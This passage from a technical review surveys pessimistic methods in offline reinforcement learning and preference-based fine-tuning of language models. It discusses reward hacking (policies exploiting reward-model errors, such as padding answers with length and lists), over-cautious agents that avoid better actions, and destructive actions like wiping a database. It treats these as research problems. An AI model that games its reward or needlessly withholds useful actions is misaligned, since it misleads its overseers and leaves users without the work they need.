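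Dropping the constraint creates a safety risk that win rates don't measure. Cohen and colleagues showed that 10 nats of divergence from the starting model can be enough for odd behaviour. With 114 nats, a policy could always give an answer that the starting model would give less than once in 10^49 attempts, so safety depends almost entirely on the reward model being right. But a tight constraint isn't always safer, because it can worsen reward hacking in later training.

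### Pessimism about comparisons

Some methods learn which of two answers people would prefer without scoring each one separately. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that naive pessimism can backfire with these methods.

Suppose people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and nobody has ever compared answer 3 with either. A policy is chosen to maximize its worst-case win rate against any opponent. If it always gives answer 1, it could lose every time to an opponent that gives answer 3, and always giving answer 3 carries the same risk against answer 1. The policy does best by giving answer 1 half the time and answer 3 the other half, which guarantees a win rate of 25%, so pessimism pushes it towards the answer with no data.

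The remedy is to let the opponent use only answers that the data cover. The policy can then guarantee at least a tie by always giving answer 1. Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that the data cover.

Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, trains two networks against each other. The policy learns to beat an opponent, which is a moving average of its own past versions. The preference model learns to predict that the policy will lose, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions on the data. PRPO does the same with a reward model. In the language-model tests, they turned off the term that ties the opponent to the data, because the starting model already resembled the source of the data.

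With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, P3O's summaries beat those of three non-pessimistic methods 63% to 66% of the time. P3O and PRPO kept summaries at about the length people preferred, while the other methods produced much longer ones. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, lengthened its summaries even though it stayed closer to the starting model than P3O or PRPO did. Staying close to the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a model is not hacking its reward.

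The results for helpful chat were mixed. P3O beat REINFORCE 54% of the time but won only 33% of comparisons with Nash-EMA, a non-pessimistic method that also trains against past versions of itself. Nash-EMA's replies were 40% to 50% longer and more than half of them were lists, which the judge favored. When Gupta and colleagues told the judge to value conciseness as well, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. The outcome therefore depended on whether the judge favored long lists, as the preference model did.

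### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. When a policy is penalised for departing from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer a probability π proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this gives the reward implied by any policy, β · log(π/π_ref), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO trains the policy so that these implied rewards predict people's choices.

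DPO and similar methods do not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their win rates rise and then fall, as they do with RLHF, and that correcting for length did not eliminate the problem.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a policy on each with a slightly cautious version of DPO, and combines the policies by giving each answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. A correction factor puts the policies on a common scale.

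The pessimistic imitator described earlier used a similar rule, but it asked a human for help with the remaining probability, whereas PEPO rescales the lowest probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier example, leaving aside the correction factor, PEPO would patch with probability 0.76, run the tests with probability 0.24 and still never wipe the database. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could do something like asking for help by answering "I do not know" after too many failed sampling attempts, because their exact sampling procedure needs more attempts when the policies disagree.

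Ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes over the data and then got much worse, while PEPO's win rate levelled off. At its best, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with the open-weight model Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, also open-weight. The better of two earlier pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three policies were enough, and adding more could hurt because each learned from less data. The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and the main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

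### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n sampling allows a simpler form of pessimism, because the developer can leave both the language model and the reward model unchanged. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a measure of how unfamiliar each answer is:

1. They take typical answers from the language model and record the reward model's internal features for each.
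2. They train a small second network to predict those features.
3. For a new answer, they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from its score, and return the answer with the highest result.

The second network's prediction error is low on answers like those it has seen and high on unfamiliar ones. Exploring agents use the same error as a bonus, hence the "curiosity" in the title.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of problems. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples, then the accuracy with 512.

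| Problems | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from extra sampling. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. The penalty doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so the last column mostly shows how misleading the reward model had become.

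The penalty also favours familiar formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following the format rather than from better reasoning.

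The second network also has to predict somewhat poorly. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, because they also predicted the features of strange answers well. Predicting the features of a random network, as an older method does, gave at most 74.9% accuracy with 512 samples.

### Correct but unusual answers

A penalty on unfamiliar answers lowers the scores of clever solutions as well as clever hacks. If the first answer in the variance example really is worth 2.0, the policy loses 0.4 each time it chooses the second. Yu and colleagues' method would likewise penalize a correct proof written in an unusual notation.

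*Sail into the Headwind* distinguishes between poor answers that look good by chance in the preference data and decent answers that look bad by chance. Pessimism is designed to address the first error and can make the second worse. If a good but unusual answer appears in only one comparison, and labels are wrong 25% of the time, it has a one-in-four chance of being recorded as the loser. An uncertainty penalty then lowers its score further, even though having so little data is also a reason to doubt the bad result. The paper's method therefore also adjusts the labels during training to reduce the influence of untrustworthy comparisons.

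Gupta and colleagues saw a drawback of pessimism in a small game with three possible answers, one of which was rare in the data. Their restricted form of pessimism kept the policy from overusing the rare answer when it was worse than the others, but when it was better, a non-pessimistic method could learn to choose it from even a little data. They recommend pessimism as a safe default when nobody knows which case applies.

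Developers can seek a second judgment on uncertain answers instead of rejecting them all. Hahami and colleagues point to a system that sends cases to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. This can preserve a good but unusual answer that a penalty would discard, provided that the stronger model has better information about it.

### Is a better answer a safer one?

The main results above are win rates, gold-model scores and accuracy on problems with known answers. They measure or estimate how much people would like the answers, or how many answers are correct, but not whether the model is less likely to deceive a user, help with a crime or misuse a tool. Yu and colleagues expect their method to carry over to safety tasks, but their main experiments test only reasoning.

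Measurements can also miss reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same trained models with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward, and with a separate language model that was not trained on that data. With the separate language model, they found more cases in which further training made answers worse. A safety evaluation that shares training data with the reward could likewise overstate safety.

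Pessimism could still plausibly improve safety. It reduces the reward for strange, overrated answers, some of which could be dangerous, so a model is less likely to learn to produce them. It helps least with familiar harms. If annotators often preferred a confident false answer to an admission of doubt, none of these penalties would do much to discourage confident false answers.

A direct test would compare two models trained to the same answer quality, one with pessimism and one without, and count their harmful or deceptive answers using labels held out from the training of both reward models. It should include prompts where the harmful answer is common in the preference data and prompts where it is rare, because pessimism should help mainly where it is rare.

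## When does pessimism make an agent too cautious?

A pessimistic agent is too cautious when its best action is rare in the data and the penalty for that rarity outweighs the action's advantage. If a less pessimistic agent trained on the same data does better on average, that is better evidence of over-caution than one missed opportunity. A single miss doesn't prove over-caution, because the agent may have been right to doubt a few lucky results.

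Too much caution can reduce safety as well as reward, because doing nothing is often well recorded and so gets only a small penalty for uncertainty. Suppose hospital records contain 900 patients whose doctors watched and waited, of whom 70% survived, and 16 similar patients who received a drug, of whom 90% survived. If the agent subtracts 1/√n from each survival rate, where n is the number of patients, waiting scores 0.67 and the drug 0.65, so the agent waits. If both averages are right, waiting leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients. Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent could hand such a decision to a mentor, but an agent that treats inaction as its safe default may have no mentor to consult.

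### Data that produce over-caution

The most obvious cause is poor data. If the older agent usually chose badly, good actions are rare in its log and so receive the largest penalties. The usual guarantee is then weak, because all the policies the log covers may be bad.

Narrow coverage has a similar effect if the recorded policy was mediocre. If it was excellent, staying close to it costs little.

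Long tasks make the problem worse, partly because penalties add up over the steps and partly because the data is spread thinly across many states. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between three actions. One leads to a "forest" of rarely visited states with good outcomes, another to a similar forest with bad outcomes, and the third to a mediocre but well-recorded path.

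Suppose 1,000 recorded runs entered the good forest and spread out over 250 states, with four visits to each. Because each state has so few visits, a penalty of 1/√n is 0.50 in all of them, and a pessimistic agent avoids the forest. But the average outcome is what matters for deciding whether to enter. The log contains 1,000 outcomes of entering, enough to estimate that average to within about 0.03.

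An agent can also be too cautious when its penalty does not match the real error. In a second example from Sharma and colleagues, one of ten actions is best, another is common but mediocre, and the other eight include dangerous actions that are hard to identify from the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) chooses the mediocre action when its penalty is strong and a dangerous one when its penalty is weak, so changing the penalty's strength only replaces one mistake with the other.

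### Relying on recorded outcomes

Sharma and colleagues' method, DPRL, replaces the penalty with a rule about which actions the agent may choose. In each state, it lists the actions that appear at least N times in the log and did at least as well, on average, as the older policy. The agent chooses from this list or, if the list is empty, defers to the older policy, which might be a doctor's decisions. In the forest example, the 1,000 recorded outcomes put the good action on the list.

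In a simulated grid, the data came from a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it usually took the worst action. DPRL did better than the other methods in the worst 5% of cases and about as well on average. Raising N made DPRL safer but lowered its average score.

Sharma and colleagues also tested DPRL on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It was the only method estimated to do better than the doctors, though no patient received its recommendations. With N = 50, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. That can suit a hospital, because doctors can review a few recommendations more easily than hundreds. But an agent working alone could not defer so often, and deferring preserves any harmful habits the doctors have.

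The method's guarantee also requires far more data than this test used. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy in the basic version is worse than the old one by at most

V_max / (1 − γ) · √( log(C / δ) / N )

where V_max is the highest possible value and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N records. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.99, C = 1,000 and 95% confidence, setting N to 50 gives a bound of about 45, although the agent can't lose more than 1. N would have to exceed about 99,000 before the bound ruled anything out.

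Another method keeps CQL's penalty but relies less on bootstrapping, which passes excess pessimism back to earlier steps just as it passes back excess optimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mix the learned estimate with what happened next in the recording:

target at step i = rᵢ + γ · [ (1 − λ) · Q(next state, new policy's action) + λ · (target at step i + 1) ]

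Suppose the penalty has pushed the learned value of the next state down to 0.30, but the target computed from the rest of the recording is 0.80. With λ = 0.5, no immediate reward and no discounting, the new target is 0.55. The resulting values describe a mixed policy that follows the older agent with probability λ at each step and the new one otherwise. Because this mixture stays closer to the data, a weaker penalty is enough to prevent overestimation.

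Kim and Oh's algorithm, Conservative Peng's Q(λ), averaged 83.5 on fifteen simulated walking datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL. It also averaged higher on eight robot-hand datasets (20.8 versus 11.7) and six mazes (66.3 versus 50.6). On tasks with a two-legged walking robot, its score depended less on the strength of the penalty, so a poorly chosen setting lowered it less.

Despite these scores, the theoretical guarantee is limited. Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the older agent, apart from sampling error, but the proof doesn't cover the new policy on its own. They also warn that the method may do worse on low-quality data, because it would rely on recordings of bad decisions. In their tests, though, it scored best or nearly best on walking data from random policies.

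### Averaging over possible worlds

NEUBAY, the algorithm Ni and colleagues present in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removes the penalty. Its agent aims to do well on average across all the worlds consistent with its data, weighted by plausibility, rather than preparing for the worst one.

Ni and colleagues first illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. The uncertainty of an ensemble of learned models was about ten times as high for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent played the first machine on all 100 turns, however good the second was. Without a penalty, the agent learned to try the second machine and then commit to whichever seemed better. This agent did much better than the pessimistic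 one when the second machine was good and slightly worse when that machine was bad.

For example, suppose the second machine is equally likely to pay out 10% or 90% of the time. An agent that always plays the first machine wins 50 times in 100 on average. An agent that tries the second machine ten times will almost certainly learn which kind it is and can then play the better machine. Over all 100 plays, it wins an average of 90 times if the second machine is good and 46 times if it is bad, for an overall average of 68.

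The advantage comes from learning during use, so the policy has to remember what has happened. Ni and colleagues train 100 models of the environment from the log and treat them as a sample of the plausible environments. Each simulated run uses one model, and the policy sees the whole history of the run, so it may be able to infer which kind of environment it is in. A coding agent trained this way might try an unfamiliar build command in a test copy of the project and go back to the usual command if the new one fails.

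Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation. NEUBAY does this with long simulated runs. After H simulated steps, the target for the first step is

r̂₁ + γ · r̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · r̂_H + γ^H · Q(state after H steps)

so any error in the final Q is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1 adds 0.90 to the target after 10 steps, 0.53 after 64, and less than 0.01 after 512.

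However, a long simulation can drift from reality. NEUBAY therefore ends a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also normalises the models' internal features, which limits how far each predicted step can move the state. The average score on twelve walking datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 when Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to a seemingly more cautious level, which 10% of the recorded steps exceed. This ended runs sooner, so they relied more on bootstrapped values, which were far too high.

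### Where penalties still help

NEUBAY achieved the best known average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. It was competitive overall but not the best. On the twelve D4RL walking datasets it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On six mazes it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment.

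Its success depended on the kind of data:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Ni and colleagues measured the effect of pessimism by adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. At a strength of 1, the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward for a simulated step with average uncertainty. The table gives average scores and excludes robot-hand and maze tasks on which the algorithm scored zero.

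| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance on average, and they significantly worsened the results on six of eight low-quality datasets. In the mazes, even the weakest penalty ruined performance. The agent earns little or no reward there until it reaches the goal, so small penalties along the way may have outweighed the reward for reaching it. The comparison somewhat favours using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's other settings without one.

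Some results also differ greatly from the averages. On hopper-medium, one of the datasets with narrow coverage, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On a small set of human demonstrations with a robot hand, it raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9. The tasks that gained most each needed a different penalty strength.

Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality data or moderate coverage, where the agent can safely learn during use. They suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

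An agent that averages over worlds can still avoid a dangerous experiment if it gives enough weight to disaster, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does. But NEUBAY's 100 models learn from the log, so if the log contains no disasters, they may all predict that a destructive command is harmless.

### Even and lopsided pessimism

The amount of pessimism may matter less than how evenly it applies to equivalent situations. Suppose a coding agent can fix the same bug in two projects that differ only in their variable names. If the penalty on the correct edit is 0.30 in both projects, the agent may still rank that edit first each time. If the penalty is 0.02 in one project and 0.30 in the other, the average is lower, but the agent may choose the wrong edit in the second project. It may also wrongly learn that variable names affect which edit is best, and apply this to new projects.

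*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves a version of this claim for tasks in which certain changes, such as rotating the whole scene, leave the value of every action the same. A neural network learns pessimistic values in a few of a task's situations, and the proof concerns how well it acts in the others.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, however low the pessimistic values are, the network will probably act optimally in new situations if the values are the same in equivalent situations and the right action's value exceeds those of the wrong ones by a large enough margin. They also prove that in some tasks, mildly pessimistic values that differ between equivalent situations are certain to do worse than extremely pessimistic values that don't. Both proofs assume an infinitely wide network and values that already lead to the right actions in training.

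The test of this idea used a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder was at one of four points on the circle, 90° apart, during training, but could be anywhere on it during testing. A perfect return was about 1. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version.

| Amount of pessimism | Test return, symmetric | Test return, lopsided |
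|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism ten times as large as the best possible return did no harm, while lopsided pessimism a hundredth as large lowered the return to 0.73. A designer who tuned only the amount of pessimism would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns.

The log determines where the penalties fall, and few logs cover equivalent situations equally. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained agents on data from one shoulder position and used 90° rotations to supply the symmetry the data lacked. With implicit Q-learning and data from a suboptimal policy, the average return was 0.32 without rotations, 0.61 with rotated copies of the data, and 0.85 when they instead penalised the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated version.

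That remedy requires the designer to know which situations are equivalent. For example, consistently renaming a variable should not change which edit is best, but most differences between software projects are less clear-cut. The experiments also used only one simple arm. Symmetry does not make an agent safe, because the agent can overrate a dangerous action equally in every equivalent situation.

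### Choosing the degree without testing

Designers usually try several penalty strengths and keep the one that works best. This means running the resulting policies in the real environment, which offline training is meant to avoid. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that researchers often do this without reporting how much testing they used. NEUBAY's scores also depend on such tests, because Ni and colleagues used them to choose two settings for each dataset.

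Jackson and colleagues measured how well ten methods do when the designer can run only a limited number of test episodes. No method did consistently well on all nine datasets. The model-based methods MOPO and MOReL did worse than plain imitation on every dataset outside the walking tasks, regardless of the number of test episodes.

Testing policies on only a few episodes can also mislead the designer. On hopper-medium, some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best return. Early in testing, each extra episode made the designer more likely to choose one of these lower-average policies.

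The easiest offline alternative is to compare the values the trained agents assign to their own policies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, ranked settings this way and found the values were too pessimistic. Underestimating every value by the same amount would not change the ranking. But when the designer is choosing how strong to make the penalty, the weakest penalty will tend to produce the highest values, even if its policy is poor.

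A separate evaluator avoids part of this problem. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the log to estimate the value of a finished policy, was more accurate than the training algorithms' own value estimates. But *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitted Q-evaluation still greatly overestimated values in several domains, and that its settings needed online tuning.

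Another method reweights recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the older agent chose randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, about one recorded episode in a million matches a given new policy that never randomises.

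Fellows and colleagues propose SOReL, a method that needs no online tests. It trains an ensemble of world-models and tunes them using an estimate of their prediction error. It then trains a policy on the ensemble and uses the median simulated return to choose the remaining settings. On standard simulated control tasks, its average error in predicting real returns was less than a quarter of fitted Q-evaluation's. A related method, TOReL, chooses settings for other offline algorithms and did about as well as online tuning or better.

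None of these methods can learn much about actions missing from the log, which are the actions pessimism is meant to handle. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that designers can't realistically tune how closely an agent sticks to the data offline, because they would have to know where their evaluation stops being reliable. It instead lets the user adjust this setting while the agent runs.

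The best degree of pessimism can also depend on tasks the designer hasn't seen. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies with different degrees of pessimism. The most pessimistic policy did best on the task it was trained for, while the most optimistic did best when the rewards and the workings of the environment had changed. The paper's method therefore trains a range of policies and chooses among them during use. This allows the choice to be based on more evidence, but some of that evidence comes from running the wrong policy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, also argue for calibrated rather than maximal pessimism, because of how pessimism affects later training.

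A designer can check offline whether a penalty tracks real error. If the log contains 10,000 test runs after an edit, the designer can hide all but ten, compute the penalised estimate from those ten, and compare it with the average of all 10,000. Repeating this for many common actions would show whether the penalty is usually too large, too small or uneven, but not whether it is right for actions nobody has tried.

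Even with perfect predictions of average return, the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give rare disasters. Suppose a coding agent with a mild penalty completes 80% of its tasks but destroys one database per thousand tasks, while with a strong penalty it completes 70% and destroys none. The mild penalty then yields 100 more completed tasks for each database lost. The strong penalty is better only if the database is worth more than those 100 tasks.

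## Can pessimistic training make later learning less safe?

Pessimistic training can make an agent perform worse for a while when it starts learning again, because learned values that are too low can lead it to abandon good behaviour. The claim that pessimistic training also increases later reward hacking is based on one seriously flawed experiment. There is better evidence that a pessimistic policy can keep an agent safe while it learns.

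In most of the work above, learning stops before the agent starts acting. In *offline-to-online* learning, the agent continues to learn after it starts acting, using the results to update its values and policy. This weakens the original case for pessimism, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and discover the mistake. It may never discover that it has underrated an action, because it will tend to avoid that action. The case for pessimism stays strong where a single trial could do serious harm.

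### Values that start too low

Suppose the older coding agent fixed 45% of bugs. Offline training produces a policy of narrow patches that fixes 60%, but it estimates the value of those patches at only 0.20. This low estimate does no harm while the values stay fixed and the patches still rank first. Then the agent starts exploring and tries careless edits, which work 35% of the time. The new results raise the estimated value of careless edits to about 0.35, above that of the patches, so the agent switches to careless edits until more experience corrects the value of the patches too.

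Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) called this *unlearning* in *Cal-QL*. They saw it when they continued to train an agent that had learned a simulated pick-and-place task with conservative Q-learning (CQL). The agent's success rate fell at first, then recovered as its value estimates rose to a realistic scale.

Their remedy is to keep the values pessimistic but *calibrated*. In every recorded state, the learned policy's average value must be at least the true value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data:

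E[Q(s, a)] ≥ V_ref(s), with actions a drawn from the learned policy

CQL's loss pushes down Q(s, a) for the learned policy's actions. Cal-QL instead pushes down the larger of Q(s, a) and V_ref(s), so the push stops once Q(s, a) falls below V_ref(s). Designers can estimate V_ref from the returns in the log, without bootstrapping. In the example, the push stops at 0.45, so an edit worth 0.35 does not displace the patch.

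The table gives average scores on 11 simulated tasks, mostly mazes and robot manipulation, before and after online training.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| CQL offline, no pessimism online | 42 | 29 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Switching off the pessimism at the start of online training did more harm than keeping it. Calibration mattered most when the data were narrow. In a maze where the logged data followed a single route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. The two methods did about equally well with diverse data.

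### Learning without the old data

Cal-QL keeps training on the old log alongside the new experience, which takes a lot of computation when the log is large. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when later training drops the old log. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to a success rate near zero and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but struggled to improve on its starting point.

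Researchers have described a "downward spiral" in the learned values. The agent's first online steps lead to states and actions slightly unlike those in the log. Each step's value is updated using the value of the next step, which pessimistic training has made very low, so the new step's value falls too. If CQL's penalty is still active, it lowers the values of untried actions further.

Zhou and colleagues propose a short warm-up in which the offline policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing. An ordinary online algorithm, with no pessimism, then learns from that experience. In their tests, this method learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods, including those that kept the old data. But Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the warm-up in *ANCHOR* and found that the warm-up did not reliably prevent an early collapse.

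Cho and colleagues also separated the effects of the old data and the penalty. Removing the old data often caused a sharp early drop. Once the old data was gone, removing CQL's penalty too gave equal or better final performance on all four tasks tested. They then tried to slow changes in the learned values, but the policy still collapsed.

A behaviour constraint worked better. ANCHOR penalises the policy for moving away from the offline policy, steadily reduces that penalty to zero, and keeps a small part of CQL's penalty throughout. It had the best average final success rate on six tasks and much less early collapse. It helps most when the offline policy is worth preserving. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the similar point that an agent should stay close to its pretrained policy or to the old data, whichever performs better.

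A constraint whose reference keeps changing can also narrow an agent's behaviour. Some methods train a model to imitate the data and use it to guide the policy. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that once the old log is gone, this model starts imitating the agent's own limited recent experience. The agent's actions become less varied, so it has less useful experience to learn from. Freezing the imitation model kept the actions varied and improved later learning.

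These experiments measure task success, so a collapse in performance is not necessarily dangerous. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, measured safety costs separately and found that pessimistic training made the agent too cautious. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, an agent that started from pessimistic offline training stayed far below the limit but earned less reward than one trained from scratch. Offline training had given unfamiliar actions high estimated costs, while most recorded actions had cost nothing, so the agent had little reason to try anything unfamiliar.

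Chen and colleagues correct this by re-estimating the offline policy's values from the same log, without the penalties, before online training starts. The new estimates tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it encourages exploration, but it would not be worth the risk where one bad action could injure somebody.

### Does a cautious start increase reward hacking?

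Sahoo and colleagues argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that pessimistic training makes later learning less safe. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, each with a different β, the strength of the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then trained each copy further on school maths problems from GSM8K, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and compared this score with the copy's real accuracy.

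To measure hacking, they divide the reward score and the accuracy at each point in training by its starting value, then subtract the accuracy result from the reward result. A positive gap means that the reward has grown more than the accuracy, relative to where each began. The total damage is the sum of the positive gaps over the run.

| Constraint strength β | Hacking damage | Disagreement among reward models |
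|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues explain the increase in three steps. A strong constraint makes the model's answers less varied, the reward models disagree more about this narrower set of answers, and further training then exploits the reward models' errors sooner.

The statistics are too weak to support this. Three numbers in random order will be increasing one time in six, so a perfect ordering of three points is not significant evidence of a trend. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 in one place and of 0.0000 in another. The second figure may come from the usual large-sample formula, which gives zero for any perfect ordering, however few the points. They report no spread across repeated runs. They also fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points, which they acknowledge is bound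 to fit exactly, and use it to recommend a maximum β of about 1.08.

The first step of the explanation is also doubtful. Before online training, the three models had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their output is), between 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, entropy rose slightly in the most constrained model and fell slightly in the least constrained one. If the explanation were right, entropy would have fallen most in the most constrained model.

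The mathematics does not support that step either. As described earlier, the ideal DPO policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one has a reward 1 point higher. With β = 0.31, the trained model writes the better answer 96% of the time. With β = 2.38, it does so 60% of the time, so the stronger constraint preserves more variety. The paper's appendix derives that entropy rises with β, but presents the derivation as proof that entropy falls. The derived result also holds only if the starting model gives every answer the same probability. Otherwise, raising β can raise or lower entropy.

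A separate experiment also suggests the opposite, though with smaller values of β. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 made a DPO-trained model favour one opening word more strongly. Its confident errors on 22,267 queries rose from 1,595 to 1,701.

Sahoo and colleagues found that the most constrained model's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. This contradicts their conclusion that a strong constraint pushes answers away from that data. The reward models' scores for those answers did differ more from one another, but the experiment does not establish why.

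The design has a more basic problem, because β also affected the penalty during online training, which was β divided by a measure of how far the model had already moved. For the same amount of movement, the penalty was therefore 7.7 times as large for the most constrained model as for the least constrained one. Any difference in the results could come from the second phase rather than the first.

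Finally, the gap was negative for most of the training, so accuracy grew more than the reward did, relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this backwards, as the reward overestimating true performance. Their damage measure also excludes the periods when the gap was negative.

In the least constrained run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which is possible only if a starting value was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues add about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If the model's measured accuracy began at zero and later reached 36%, dividing 0.36 by that constant would give about 3 million. The run with the least "damage" may therefore have included a large improvement in accuracy, or at least in putting answers in the format that the checker required. Because each run has its own starting values, the three damage figures also aren't on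 a common scale.

The experiment does not settle whether a strong constraint makes later reward hacking worse. A better test would use the same online penalty for all three models, repeat each run several times, and report reward and accuracy separately. It would also take its online training problems from outside the GSM8K test set, which Sahoo and colleagues used for both training and evaluation.

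Even a sound version of the experiment would provide little evidence about pessimistic values, because it varied a behaviour constraint. The reward was the average of the three models' scores, with nothing subtracted for disagreement. The pessimistic reward ensembles described earlier do make that subtraction, and they usually reduced over-optimisation.

### Keeping uncertain actions within reach

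A more plausible worry is that pessimistic training prevents an agent from discovering better behaviour later. If training leaves the agent with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a useful command, it will need a million attempts on average to choose it once, compared with a hundred attempts if the chance is one in a hundred.

Ni and colleagues make this argument in their September 2026 position paper, citing evidence that online reinforcement learning of language models often changes how common existing behaviours are but doesn't reliably discover new ones. Online training may therefore make an action even rarer if offline training has nearly eliminated it. They want offline training to produce an "adaptive policy prior", a policy that uses its past experience, still tries some uncertain actions, and changes course when they fail. NEUBAY, which averages over plausible worlds, is one example.

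The paper reports no new experiments. It acknowledges that some pessimism may still be necessary and that inflated values become a problem again once designers relax it. The argument also has a drawback for safety. A command that would speed up the build and one that would wipe the database may both be missing from the log, and a policy that can still try the first may also be able to try the second.

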